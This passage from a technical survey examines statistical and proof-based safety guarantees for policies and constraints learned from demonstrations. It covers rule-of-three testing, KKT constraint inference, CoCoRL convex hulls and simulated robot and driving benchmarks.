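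*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead maximises the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. On random grids, this improved the worst cases but lowered the mean return. The policy that was optimal for the true reward scored poorly on the worst-10% average because it was not designed to avoid states whose reward the data left uncertain.

Another response to a weak bound is to collect more demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a policy's probability of losing ε or more to be at most δ. Assuming a softmax demonstrator, it proves that as long as no policy meets this requirement, another demonstration is expected to be informative in at least one state.

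### Why a small loss can hide violations

Suppose a hazard has a weight of −0.01 and the other features share the remaining 0.99. A discounted total of 1 on the hazard feature lowers the return by only 0.01. With γ = 0.9, a policy that stays in the hazard forever accumulates a total of 10, which lowers its return by 0.1. Even the collision-free driver's bound of 0.85 is far too loose to exclude such a policy.

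Even a loss bound of zero would not ensure safety, because loss is measured against the optimal policy for the reward, which may itself be unsafe. On the second of the two maps, with p = 1, the optimal policy goes through the hazard, so it has zero loss even though every run breaks the ban.

Brown and Niekum point out that any other quantity that depends on the reward and the policy can replace the loss in step 2. But if the hazard is known, the probability of entering it depends only on the policy and the dynamics. It would be the same for every sampled reward, so sampling rewards would be unnecessary.

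### When matching features does bound violations

Abbeel and Ng's method matches the expert's feature expectations, which can limit violations if one of the features records whether the system is in the hazard. If this feature is 1 inside the hazard and 0 elsewhere, an expert who never enters has an expected discounted total of zero on it. A learned policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's then has an expected discounted total of at most ε on the same feature.

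A run that first enters the hazard at step t adds at least γ^t to that run's total. If t is at most T, this is at least γ^T. The average total is therefore at least γ^T times the probability of entering within T steps, which gives

P(enter the hazard within T steps) ≤ ε / γ^T

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and T = 64, the bound is 0.01 / 0.526, or 1.9%. It does not depend on the hazard's weight in the learned reward, and it certifies the policy rather than the reward.

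Discounting makes the bound weaker as runs get longer. With the same ε and γ, the bound exceeds 100% after 458 steps, or 46 seconds at ten decisions per second. With γ = 0.9, it exceeds 100% after 43 steps. A hard constraint requires a bound of zero, which is possible only if ε is zero.

The driving results of Abbeel and Ng allow a similar calculation without discounting. The expert's lane figures match whole numbers of steps out of the 1,200 in a two-minute drive, so they are shares of driving time. The nice driver's learned policy scored 0.0001 on collisions, or about 0.12 collision steps per drive. The probability of a collision cannot exceed the expected number of collision steps, so at most about 12% of drives contain a collision. The true share is lower if a typical collision lasts several steps.

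The bound also needs the expert's hazard total to be zero in fact, not just in the recorded runs. If the engineer has to estimate the expert's totals from data, the general guarantee is very demanding. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of demonstrations is enough to come within ε of the expert's value with probability 1 − δ, where k is now the number of features:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

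For ten features, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the theorem's bound is about 12 billion demonstrations. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Counting clean runs

An engineer can bound a fixed policy's violation rate directly by running it and counting violations. This requires no prior or model of the demonstrator. If each run has probability p of a violation, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

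If a policy completes n runs without failing, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit shrinks with more runs but never reaches zero. A thousand clean runs give a limit of 0.3%. A limit of one in a million takes three million clean runs, and the one-in-a-billion rates familiar from aviation take three billion. A single failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

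A limit on one policy's failure rate must be calculated from that policy's runs alone. All 10,000 quadrotor runs with Yun, Li and Azizan's projection layer were safe, but they came from ten separately trained policies with 1,000 runs each. The limit for any one policy is therefore 0.3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 runs of a single policy would give.

Testing several versions of a policy also raises the chance that one passes by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 versions and releases the first to complete n clean runs. If every version fails at a rate of 3/n, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

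The runs must also be a fair sample. Zhou and Li's 10,000 grid demonstrations included only safe runs, so applying the rule of three to them would put the expert's violation probability below 0.03%, when the correct figure is 24.6%.

### New roads and repeated runs

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) treats each environment as a task drawn from an unknown distribution, because a thousand runs on one road are not independent evidence about other roads. The method samples tasks, runs the fixed policy several times on each, and computes a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance on that task. For success-or-failure outcomes, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact and also handles samples containing failures. A theorem then combines the per-task bounds into a guarantee about new tasks, allowing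 for the chance that a few of the bounds are wrong.

Suppose the policy completes 1,000 runs on each of 200 tasks without a failure. At the 99.99% confidence level that Schnitzer and colleagues use for single tasks, each task's success probability is at least 99.08%. Their theorem then gives 99% overall confidence that the policy succeeds at least 99% of the time on about 93% of new tasks. The policy could still fail every time on the other 7%.

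Where even one failure is unacceptable, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a different guarantee, which bounds the chance of failure on a single run in a new task. It can use only one run from each sampled task. With 200 clean runs on 200 different tasks, the upper bound at 99% confidence is 2.3%, and the other 199,800 runs would not improve it. Someone testing a vehicle against a hard limit therefore gains more from testing in new environments than from repeating runs in the same ones.

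The experiments used 50 to 200 tasks with 100 to 1,000 runs each, on grids and simulated robots. The guarantees held in every case when checked against estimates from ten million runs per environment. The method needs no model of the dynamics, so a larger state space does not weaken it. Its guarantees were tighter than those of the earlier interval-MDP method by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker on two grid problems, and the advantage was larger on the bigger grid.

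These bounds all assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to the real world for future work. Even a small change in the distribution can push the failure rate well above the bound. If 3,000 clean runs on dry roads give an upper limit of 0.1%, and 1% of the vehicle's later runs are on ice, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%.

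### Certifying the recorded data

A statistical certificate can cover a policy's training data before the policy is trained. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) start with recorded runs, some of which exceed a cost budget. They train a scoring model on pairs of short clips, each pair labelled only with which clip is safer. They then keep the highest-scoring runs and train a policy to copy them.

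The procedure sets the cut-off using 200 randomly chosen runs, each labelled with one bit for whether it exceeded the budget. It first tests the top 15% of runs by score, then larger selections, and stops at the first selection that fails. About 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall in the top 15%. If the dataset is large, that first test passes when at most four of these are unsafe.

The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the runs are unsafe. This holds for any distribution of runs and however bad the scores are, provided the 200 runs are a random sample and correctly labeled. If even the first selection fails, the procedure reports that it has no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead.

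On 15 simulated tasks, the procedure certified only four selections, while the trained policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 tasks. The 10% is the chance that the procedure issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. On one task, the procedure issued certificates in less than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong.

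The certificate covers the training data, not the policy trained on it. In a swimming task reported by Haroon and Fleming, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even when all the training runs were within budget, the resulting policy exceeded the average-cost budget on three of the 15 tasks.

They therefore tested the trained policies separately, again recording one bit per run. Pooling the runs from all 15 tasks, they obtained an upper limit of 22.4% on the probability that a run exceeds its budget, compared with 62.7% for policies that copied all the data. The pooled figure is an average over tasks, so it does not bound the failure rate on any particular task.

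## Forbidden regions proved from safe demonstrations

The methods so far require someone to define violations by listing unsafe states, labelling runs or naming a hazard feature. Inverse constraint learning instead infers the constraint from demonstrations that obeyed it. Most such methods are supported only by experiments, but a few have proofs. Some of these proofs guarantee that particular states are forbidden or safe, and others guarantee that particular policies keep average costs within the demonstrators' limits.

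### Cheaper paths that the expert avoided

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, consider an expert who reaches a goal by the permitted path with the lowest value of some objective, such as path length. The engineer knows this objective and the robot's dynamics. If the robot could have followed a path with a lower value, the expert must have avoided it because of a rule the engineer doesn't know, so at least one state on that path is forbidden.

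To find out which states these are, the method divides the space into cells and proceeds in three steps:

1. Sample cheaper paths. The program starts from one feasible path that costs less than the demonstration, picks a random direction in the space of paths, moves a random distance that keeps the path cheap and feasible, and repeats. With enough steps, this technique, called hit-and-run sampling, draws evenly from all such paths.
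2. Write down what each path implies. Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. Along a demonstration, the values add up to 0. Along a cheaper path, they add up to at least 1. An integer program looks for a map of safe and forbidden cells that satisfies all these conditions.
3. Test each cell that no demonstration visited. The program declares the cell safe and solves the problem again. If no map fits, the cell is certainly forbidden.

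Suppose a cheaper path crosses cells A, B and C, so that

O(A) + O(B) + O(C) ≥ 1

Other safe demonstrations visit A and B, so O(A) and O(B) are zero. If C were also safe, the sum would be zero, so C must be forbidden. Without the demonstration through B, the forbidden cells could be B alone, C alone, or both, so the method could not mark either cell with certainty.

A long lower-cost path therefore provides little information. If it crosses five undecided cells, it rules out only the maps in which all five are safe, or 1 in 32. Chou and colleagues get more information from each sample by varying a short stretch of the demonstration and keeping the rest fixed. A sample with only one undecided cell can rule out half the maps.

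A 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region illustrates this. The grid has 2^25, or about 34 million, possible maps of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations alone leave 256 maps, and adding the paths that score better than the demonstrations on the task objective leaves three. The three maps disagree about two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. More demonstrations would not help, because no task has a better-scoring path that crosses only one of the two.

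### Only the edge of a region is provable

Without further knowledge of the constraint, the method can prove a state forbidden only if every other state on some path with a higher reward than the demonstration is known to be safe. The states just before and after the forbidden state on that path are then safe, so the forbidden state must lie within one step of the region's boundary. If a robot moves at most half a metre per step, the method can prove at most the outer half metre of a block forbidden.

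Proving the whole edge forbidden would be enough for a planner, because the robot can't reach the middle without landing in the edge first. But the method usually leaves parts of the edge undecided. When the cost is path length, it can't prove any state along a long straight wall forbidden, because no shorter path has just one state inside the wall.

A second theorem in the 2018 paper guarantees that every state the method marks as forbidden is in fact forbidden. It assumes that each cell is either entirely safe or entirely forbidden, and that every sampled path has a recorded point in each cell it crosses. Without the second assumption, a path might cross a forbidden cell between two recorded points, and the method could mark the wrong cell as forbidden.

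The experiments do not enforce this second assumption. Without it, the theorem guarantees only that the marked states are no farther from the forbidden region than the vehicle travels during the sampled stretch. In one experiment, people steered a simulated car for up to 19.1 seconds, so the guarantee there is very weak. The paper reports actual errors much smaller than this worst case.

A safety certificate requires the opposite guarantee, that every forbidden cell is marked. Without it, a planner that avoids every marked cell may still enter a forbidden one that the method missed. Safety is certain only if the planner stays in cells that a demonstrator visited, because the data can never rule out that an unvisited cell is forbidden.

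Knowing what the constraint depends on helps a great deal. In another test, a robot had to cross hilly ground while avoiding slopes steep enough to make it slip. Because the engineer knew that the limit concerned the slope, one demonstration was enough to recover the limit exactly. The recovered limit also applies to hillsides that nobody visited.

People rarely find the lowest-cost path, so the method needs a margin. If the expert's cost may be up to a fraction δ above the optimum, a path is certainly forbidden only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.1 and a demonstrated path of 11 m, only paths shorter than 10 m count as evidence. For the human steering data, Chou and colleagues instead assigned a probability of being unsafe to paths with 90% to 100% of the demonstration's cost. The resulting map had the largest error in any of their experiments.

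### Replacing sampled paths with optimality conditions

Sampling becomes difficult when the dynamics are complicated, and a grid becomes too large when the constraint has many dimensions. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions instead. These are equations and inequalities that hold for a locally optimal path, meaning one that no small permitted change would make cheaper. For a path x with cost c(x) and an unknown constraint g(x, θ) ≤ 0, the main conditions are:

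- g(x, θ) ≤ 0, so the path obeys the constraint.
- λ ≥ 0 and λ g(x, θ) = 0, so the multiplier λ can be positive only where the path touches the constraint.
- ∇c + λ∇g = 0, so any remaining pull towards a lower cost is exactly balanced by the constraint.

The full version has similar terms for the known constraints, including the dynamics.

For example, suppose a robot on a rail chooses its stopping position x to minimize (x − 10)², but must not go beyond an unknown limit θ. If it stops at 6, the gradient is −8, so the constraint's Lagrange multiplier λ must be 8. Since λ is positive, the robot must be at the limit, so θ is 6. If it stops at 10, the gradient and λ are both zero, so θ could be any value from 10 upwards.

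In realistic problems, θ contains numbers such as the positions of an obstacle's edges. A mixed-integer linear program searches for values of θ and the multipliers that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration. Often many values of θ fit, so the method marks a state as safe or unsafe only if the state has that status under all of them. To test whether a state is safe, the method adds the requirement that the state is unsafe. If no θ then fits, the state is safe.

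The true θ is one of the values that satisfy the conditions, so any label that holds for all of those values also holds for the true θ. The labels are therefore correct, and a planner can enter states that no demonstrator visited, as long as the method has marked them as safe.

However, the proof assumes that the engineer knows the form of the constraint. If the engineer assumes a single box-shaped obstacle and the demonstrations determine all its edges, the method marks everything outside the box as safe, including any second obstacle that no demonstrator came near. The method can add a second box when one box cannot explain the demonstrations, but an obstacle that never influenced a demonstration does not trigger this step.

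The engineer doesn't need to know the cost exactly, because the program can treat the cost's weights as unknowns. How much this weakens the result depends on how well the possible costs could explain the demonstrations without a constraint. In one example, the method recovered an obstacle exactly even though 20 weights were unknown, because all of them had to be positive. When only two weights were unknown but they could be negative, it could not mark any state as safe or unsafe, because a demonstrator who wanted a long path would have made the same detours without an obstacle.

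Local optimality is a weaker assumption than global optimality, so in principle it proves less. In another example, sampling paths with a lower objective value than the demonstrations proves that part of a box is forbidden. The KKT conditions for local optimality prove nothing in this case, because an obstacle as thin as a line would also explain the demonstrations.

### Tests on a robot arm and a quadrotor

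Chou and colleagues tested the KKT method on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that serves drinks at a bar. The method was given five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality and had to learn 15 numbers describing the bar top, the cabinet, the permitted tilt of the drink and a box around the customer that the arm must not enter. It took 17 seconds, and the states it marked as safe and unsafe matched the true regions.

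The theorem does not cover this result because the human demonstrations were only approximately optimal. According to the paper, a guarantee is difficult in this case because there is no general link between how far a path's cost exceeds the optimum and how far the path departs from the KKT conditions. An earlier method that sampled lower-cost paths did not learn that the bar top and cabinet were off limits.

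In the second test, a simulated quadrotor carried a delicate load past two buildings. The method had to learn 23 numbers from six computer-generated flights, describing the buildings and the limits on tilt, turning rate and control effort. It modeled the buildings as boxes, starting with one and adding a second when no single box could explain the flights. It was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each cost weight, while the sampling method was given the exact cost function. The sampling method did about as well on some of the simpler limits but did poorly on the buildings.

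In both tests, a planner then found new paths through the states marked as safe. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* that this isn't always possible, because the guaranteed-safe region can be tiny or disconnected. They therefore compute all the constraints that fit the demonstrations, give each a probability, and plan paths with a stated probability of being safe. The vehicle updates these probabilities as its sensors detect obstacles.

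In a simulated quadrotor maze, this approach had an average cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that stayed in the guaranteed-safe region. This approach also stayed out of the unavoidable-failure set, which it computed from a simplified model of the quadrotor, so entering uncertain space did not make a collision inevitable.

In another test, no path could satisfy every possible constraint within the time allowed. The planner violated the true constraint an average of 0.54 times per task. A planner that considered only a sample of the possible constraints averaged 1.30 violations, and one that treated all uncertain space as free averaged 9.10. The first result is good for a difficult task, but a hard constraint allows no violations. The stated probability of safety also depends on the prior, which in these experiments made all constraints that fit the demonstrations equally likely.

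### A safe set for drivers with different goals

Unlike the methods above, Lindner and colleagues' CoCoRL algorithm does not require most of the demonstrator's cost function to be known. It is intended for demonstrators who obey the same limits but have different, unknown rewards, such as one driver turning left and another turning right at the same junction. The limits are constraints on expected costs, and each cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

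Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the feature expectations of two safe policies. For any cost with weights u and budget ξ that both policies respect, u · μ₁ and u · μ₂ are at most ξ. If a mixture follows the first policy on a share q of runs and the second on the rest, its expected cost is

q(u · μ₁) + (1 − q)(u · μ₂) ≤ ξ

The mixture is therefore safe too, whatever the weights and budget are, and the same is true of mixtures of more than two policies. The feature expectations of these mixtures fill the convex hull of those of the demonstrated policies, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. CoCoRL computes this hull, turns its sides into cost limits, and uses a standard CMDP solver to find the best policy for a new reward within those limits.

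Suppose the two features measure speeding and following too closely, and three safe drivers have totals of (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5). The hull is a triangle. A new policy with totals of (2, 2) lies inside it and is safe. A policy with totals of (4, 4) lies outside, even though one safe driver has a higher speeding total and another has a higher following total. The true limit might be that the two totals can add up to at most 6, which all three drivers respect but the (4, 4) policy breaks.

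The same reasoning applies to every policy outside the hull, because the sides of the hull might be the true limits. CoCoRL's safe set is therefore the largest that anyone can guarantee without further assumptions. It excludes a driver who never speeds or follows too closely, with totals of (0, 0), because the guarantee does not rely on lower totals being safer. An engineer who assumes they are safer can also accept any policy whose totals are both no higher than those of some point in the triangle.

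The safety guarantee does not require optimal demonstrators. If they are optimal, though, and new rewards come from the same distribution as theirs, the best policy in the hull eventually becomes as good as the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulate. Optimality also lets us prove that some policies are unsafe, by an argument like the one about lower-cost paths. If a policy earns more than a demonstrator's policy under every reward that explains the demonstrator's choice, it must break a safety limit.

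The hull also remains valid when the dynamics change, because the limits apply to the totals themselves, whereas a learned reward is generally not guaranteed to remain valid. The engineer only has to compute the new policy's totals under the new dynamics.

### How many runs the hull needs

In practice, an engineer has to estimate the demonstrators' totals from a finite number of runs. With d features, n limits and k demonstrated policies, Lindner and colleagues state that it is enough to record

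m > d log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

runs of each policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the estimated hull then exceeds a budget by more than ε. However, the proof leaves out a square when it applies a standard inequality, so the formula can give too small a number. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of a run is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the inequality gives

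m > log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

With four features, four limits, 200 demonstrated policies, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 19,400 runs of each policy. The corrected formula requires about 48,400, and no human driver will repeat a trip even as often as the published formula requires.

The engineer can remove the excess ε by building a smaller hull that allows for the uncertainty in each estimate. With high probability, every policy in this hull satisfies the true limits. The hull takes a lot of computation to build when there are many features, and it can be empty if the estimates are too uncertain.

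### CoCoRL against inverse reinforcement learning

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with four baselines. Three are versions of maximum-entropy IRL. The first averages the rewards learned from separate demonstrations, the second learns a penalty shared by all the demonstrations, and the third learns a shared penalty when the true rewards are known. The fourth baseline chooses the demonstrated policy that performs best under the new reward.

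The first tests used 10 by 10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. This remained true when the goals moved and when the randomness in the agent's moves was removed. The IRL methods generally broke the limits. In a supplementary analysis with the goals and randomness unchanged, two of them became safe with more demonstrations, but their policies earned less than the best safe policy. Copying a demonstrated policy worked as well as CoCoRL except when the randomness was removed, which made the copied policy unsafe.

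The second set of tests used a simulated four-way junction, with limits on speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. CoCoRL was safe in every setting and achieved high returns after about 200 demonstrations. In one setting, all the demonstrators turned left or right and the new task was to drive straight on. In another, the surrounding drivers were defensive in the demonstrations and aggressive in the test.

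This safety record is partly due to a fallback that kept the car still before the junction, where it earned no reward, whenever the solver failed to find a policy within the hull. These failures happened especially when the hull was small. Every policy the solver did find within the hull was safe.

The IRL policies usually avoided crashes, and crashes also reduced the reward, but the policies violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the learned penalty was combined with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

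### When the hull gives a hard constraint

In the driving tests, a policy that counted as safe could still collide, because the limit on collisions was 0.05, which the paper describes as collisions in fewer than 5% of steps.

The hull gives a hard constraint only if every demonstrated policy has a true collision total of exactly zero, as it must when the limit is zero. Every point in the hull then also has a total of zero, which rules out collisions just as a budget of zero does.

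Estimating the totals from data weakens this result, since no number of collision-free trips proves that the collision rate is zero. CoCoRL's implementation also weakens it, though by less. If all the demonstrated totals for a feature are zero, the hull is flat in that direction, and the implementation allows small deviations from zero to avoid numerical problems.

### What each guarantee assumes

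| | Cheaper paths | KKT conditions | CoCoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer must know | Cost, dynamics | Form of the cost and the constraint, smooth dynamics | Features that determine the costs |
| Demonstrators | Safe, within a known margin of the optimum | Safe, locally optimal | Safe |
| What the proof covers | Some forbidden states | Some safe and some forbidden states | Some policies with permitted average costs |
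| Hard constraint | Yes | Yes | Only if the demonstrated totals are zero |

Needing to know the cost is a problem for IRL, where the reward is unknown. If the robot on the rail stopped at 6 because its true cost is lowest there, a method that assumes a cost of (x − 10)² infers a limit that does not exist. Here the mistake only makes the robot too cautious, but a wrong cost can also exclude the true constraint from those that fit the demonstrations, and the KKT method can then mark forbidden states as safe.

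*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) relaxes the requirement for known dynamics by learning a model of them from the demonstrations. It uses the model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward and, as in the 2018 work, treats this behaviour as evidence of what is forbidden. When the constraint's form is known, the paper analyses how errors in the learned dynamics affect the inferred constraint. When the form is unknown, a neural network represents the constraint, and training only penalises departures from the KKT conditions, so a small penalty doesn't prove that the network has found the true boundary.

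All the proofs assume that every demonstration was safe, which is often untrue of recorded traffic. In the example with three cells, if the demonstrator who crossed B broke the rule there, the method marks B as safe and C as forbidden when the reverse may be true. A reckless driver can cause a similar error in CoCoRL. Adding a driver with totals of (9, 1) to the three safe drivers stretches the triangle to include a policy with totals of (7, 1), whose sum exceeds the limit of 6.

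## Simulation experiments on inferred constraints

Proofs about inferred constraints require knowledge that engineers often lack, such as the form of the constraint or the features that determine it. A larger body of research tests inferred constraints in simulation instead. Researchers fit a constraint to demonstrations, train a policy to respect it, and count how often the policy breaks the true limit. On the harder tasks, the trained policies still break limits that the demonstrators never broke.

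### The most likely constraint

Much of this research builds on *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019). The method assumes that the engineer knows the task reward and the possible moves. It uses the maximum-entropy model, in which a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Forbidding a state excludes every path through it and raises the probability of the remaining paths. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that excludes the paths with the most total probability without excluding any demonstrated path.

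Suppose a robot has three routes to its goal, and the model without constraints gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Ten demonstrators all take the third route, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion under this model. Forbidding the first route raises the third route's probability to 25%, while forbidding the second raises it to 14%, so the method forbids the first route before it considers the second.

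Forbidding an unvisited state never makes the demonstrations less likely, so without a limit the method would forbid everything the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one forbidden state, action or feature at a time, always choosing the one that deletes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next addition would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. At every stage, this search has deleted at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would delete. This bound applies only to fit and does not limit how many real hazards the method misses.

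The first test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a 9 by 9 grid. The method found forbidden features, actions and states, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right of the start, so agents would rarely make that move even without the ban. The omission does no harm on this task, but it could on a new task with a goal at the top left. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, many of the inferred constraints were false.

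In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but marked only some of its cells, and it added three constraints that did not exist. Both tests measured how well the constraints fitted the data, but not how often a policy trained with them would break the true limits.

### A neural network instead of a list

A list of forbidden states is impractical when positions and speeds are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replace it with a neural network that gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Training alternates between two steps:

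1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost, computed from the network's scores, close to zero.
2. Raise the network's scores on the demonstrations and lower them on runs of the new policy. An extra term favours scores near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

If the policy finds a high-reward shortcut that no demonstrator took, step 2 lowers the scores along it, so the next policy has to take a different path. The method needs a simulator but no equations for the dynamics.

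The tests used one demonstration on a small grid track, 10 for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and 45 for a four-legged robot called Ant. On the track, the agent earned points for entering marked tiles, and it could cheat by repeatedly stepping on and off the same tile. The two robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the true constraint banned them from going more than 3 units back. The method and a simpler baseline that adds the logarithm of the network's score to the reward both reached expert-level performance on all three tasks. A network trained only once, to tell demonstrations from unconstrained runs, did much worse.

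Anwar and colleagues then applied the constraints inferred for the Ant to two other robots, a simple point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level reward with the constraint from the full method. With the baselines' constraints, they committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained to ignore the limit. The baselines' constraints were too restrictive, which a violation count alone would not have shown.

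### Ordinary IRL does the same job

Step 1 contains another loop, which adjusts a multiplier on the cost until the policy meets its budget. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this loop is unnecessary. A cost of 2 with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 10 with a multiplier of 1, so a network that can output costs of any size can learn the right size directly. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL, in which the policy maximises r − c, where r is the known task reward and c is the learned penalty.

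Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had a limit on horizontal position. The main baseline was an existing implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method. They gave every method the same expert data and trained it five times on each robot. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation and the reward earned before the first violation, and summarised each measure with four statistics, including the mean and the median.

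Basic IRL had a significantly lower violation rate than the baseline on three of the four statistics, with similar or better reward. A version with extra steps to stabilise training also earned significantly more reward on all four. However, results for individual robots varied widely between training runs. The two approaches also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the experiment does not establish that IRL is always better.

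In another test, 20%, 50% or 80% of the HalfCheetah demonstrations contained at least one violation. Both the improved IRL method and the baseline still had violation rates near zero. Scobee and Sastry's method could not have learned the limit from these data, because it rejects any constraint that even one demonstration violates.

The simpler method learns a penalty whose size suits only the training task. Hugessen and colleagues point out that a new task requires rescaling the penalty. Lindner and colleagues saw the same problem at their simulated junction.

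### Harder tasks with human demonstrations

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 keyboard-controlled human demonstrations for each of four tasks. A point robot had to reach a goal among hazards or circle inside a boundary, and a car had to press buttons or push an object. None of the demonstrations broke a safety rule.

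The SafeQIL method trains a network to estimate whether a state could have come from the demonstrations, but it does not produce an explicit constraint. The policy receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also uses the value of a similar demonstrated state to limit the estimated value of an unfamiliar one. This discourages the policy from exploring unfamiliar states just because they appear to offer high reward.

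The baselines included VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints, and an imitation method that ignores the task reward. Each method had three training runs, with 40 test episodes after each run. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, then the average reward.

| Method | Goal | Circle | Buttons | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 34.2 / 5.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 57.2 / −0.6 |
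| VICRL | 63.0 / 21.9 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 55.8 / −9.1 |
| Imitation | 44.8 / 7.2 | 34.0 / 11.9 | 98.2 / 0.1 | 88.0 / 0.8 |
| No constraint | 49.2 / 27.5 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 |
| Human | 0 / 11.4 | 0 / 24.3 | 0 / 14.1 | 0 / 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with a policy that ignored safety. It also had a lower cost on every task than Anwar and colleagues' method, which the researchers tried with two sets of parameters. But no learned policy came close to zero cost on all four tasks, and the people also earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of them.

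Three training runs are also too few to tell similar methods apart. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, larger than the average cost. On the goal task, removing the limit on values lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0 but raised the standard deviation from 2.7 to 14.0, so it is unclear which version is safer.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned the methods to improve the trade-off between reward and true safety cost. An engineer who does not know the constraint can't measure that cost without someone to label violations. The results in the table may therefore be better than the same methods would achieve in practice.

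### Learning without unsafe data

Methods that learn from recordings alone avoid new trial runs, but they usually need some recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour to show what the demonstrators avoided. Zhang and colleagues generate this behaviour with a model instead. Their method, called CF-KKT, has four steps:

1. Learn a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, change the actions at random in 64 different ways, and predict what would have happened.
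3. Keep the predicted runs that would have earned more than the demonstrator's own actions, including an estimate of the rewards still to come after the last step.
4. Train a neural network to give these runs a high average cost and the demonstrations a low one. Further terms penalise departures from an approximate form of the KKT conditions.

If the demonstrator is optimal and the model and value estimates are exact, every run kept in step 3 must break the constraint somewhere, for the same reason that the lower-cost paths do in Chou and colleagues' method. In practice, the model and the estimates come from limited data, so some of these runs may be safe.

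The main experiment used five simulated robots, with 50 expert demonstrations for each. The strongest competing method, ICSDICE, also received 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. The table shows the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode over ten training runs. The second-to-last column shows CF-KKT's result when a neural network trained to predict the reward replaced the known reward. The last column shows the reward CF-KKT obtained with the known reward.

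| Limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT, learned reward | Reward, CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 1,130 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 2,449 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 454 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 2,338 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 410 |

With the known reward, CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five tasks. It earned more reward on the second and third tasks and less on the others. Another baseline had fewer violations on the Walker task, 37.6 per episode, but earned much less reward.

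Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint without unsafe data, but they trained the final policies on the 200,000 possibly unsafe steps as well, after removing those that the learned constraint forbade.

In the learned-reward column, which matters most for IRL, violations rose roughly two- to sixfold and exceeded those of ICSDICE on two tasks. The KKT conditions depend on how the reward changes from one state to the next, and a network can get these changes wrong even when it predicts the reward well on average. Also training the network to match the true reward's gradients reduced violations on every task, but an engineer using IRL does not have those gradients.

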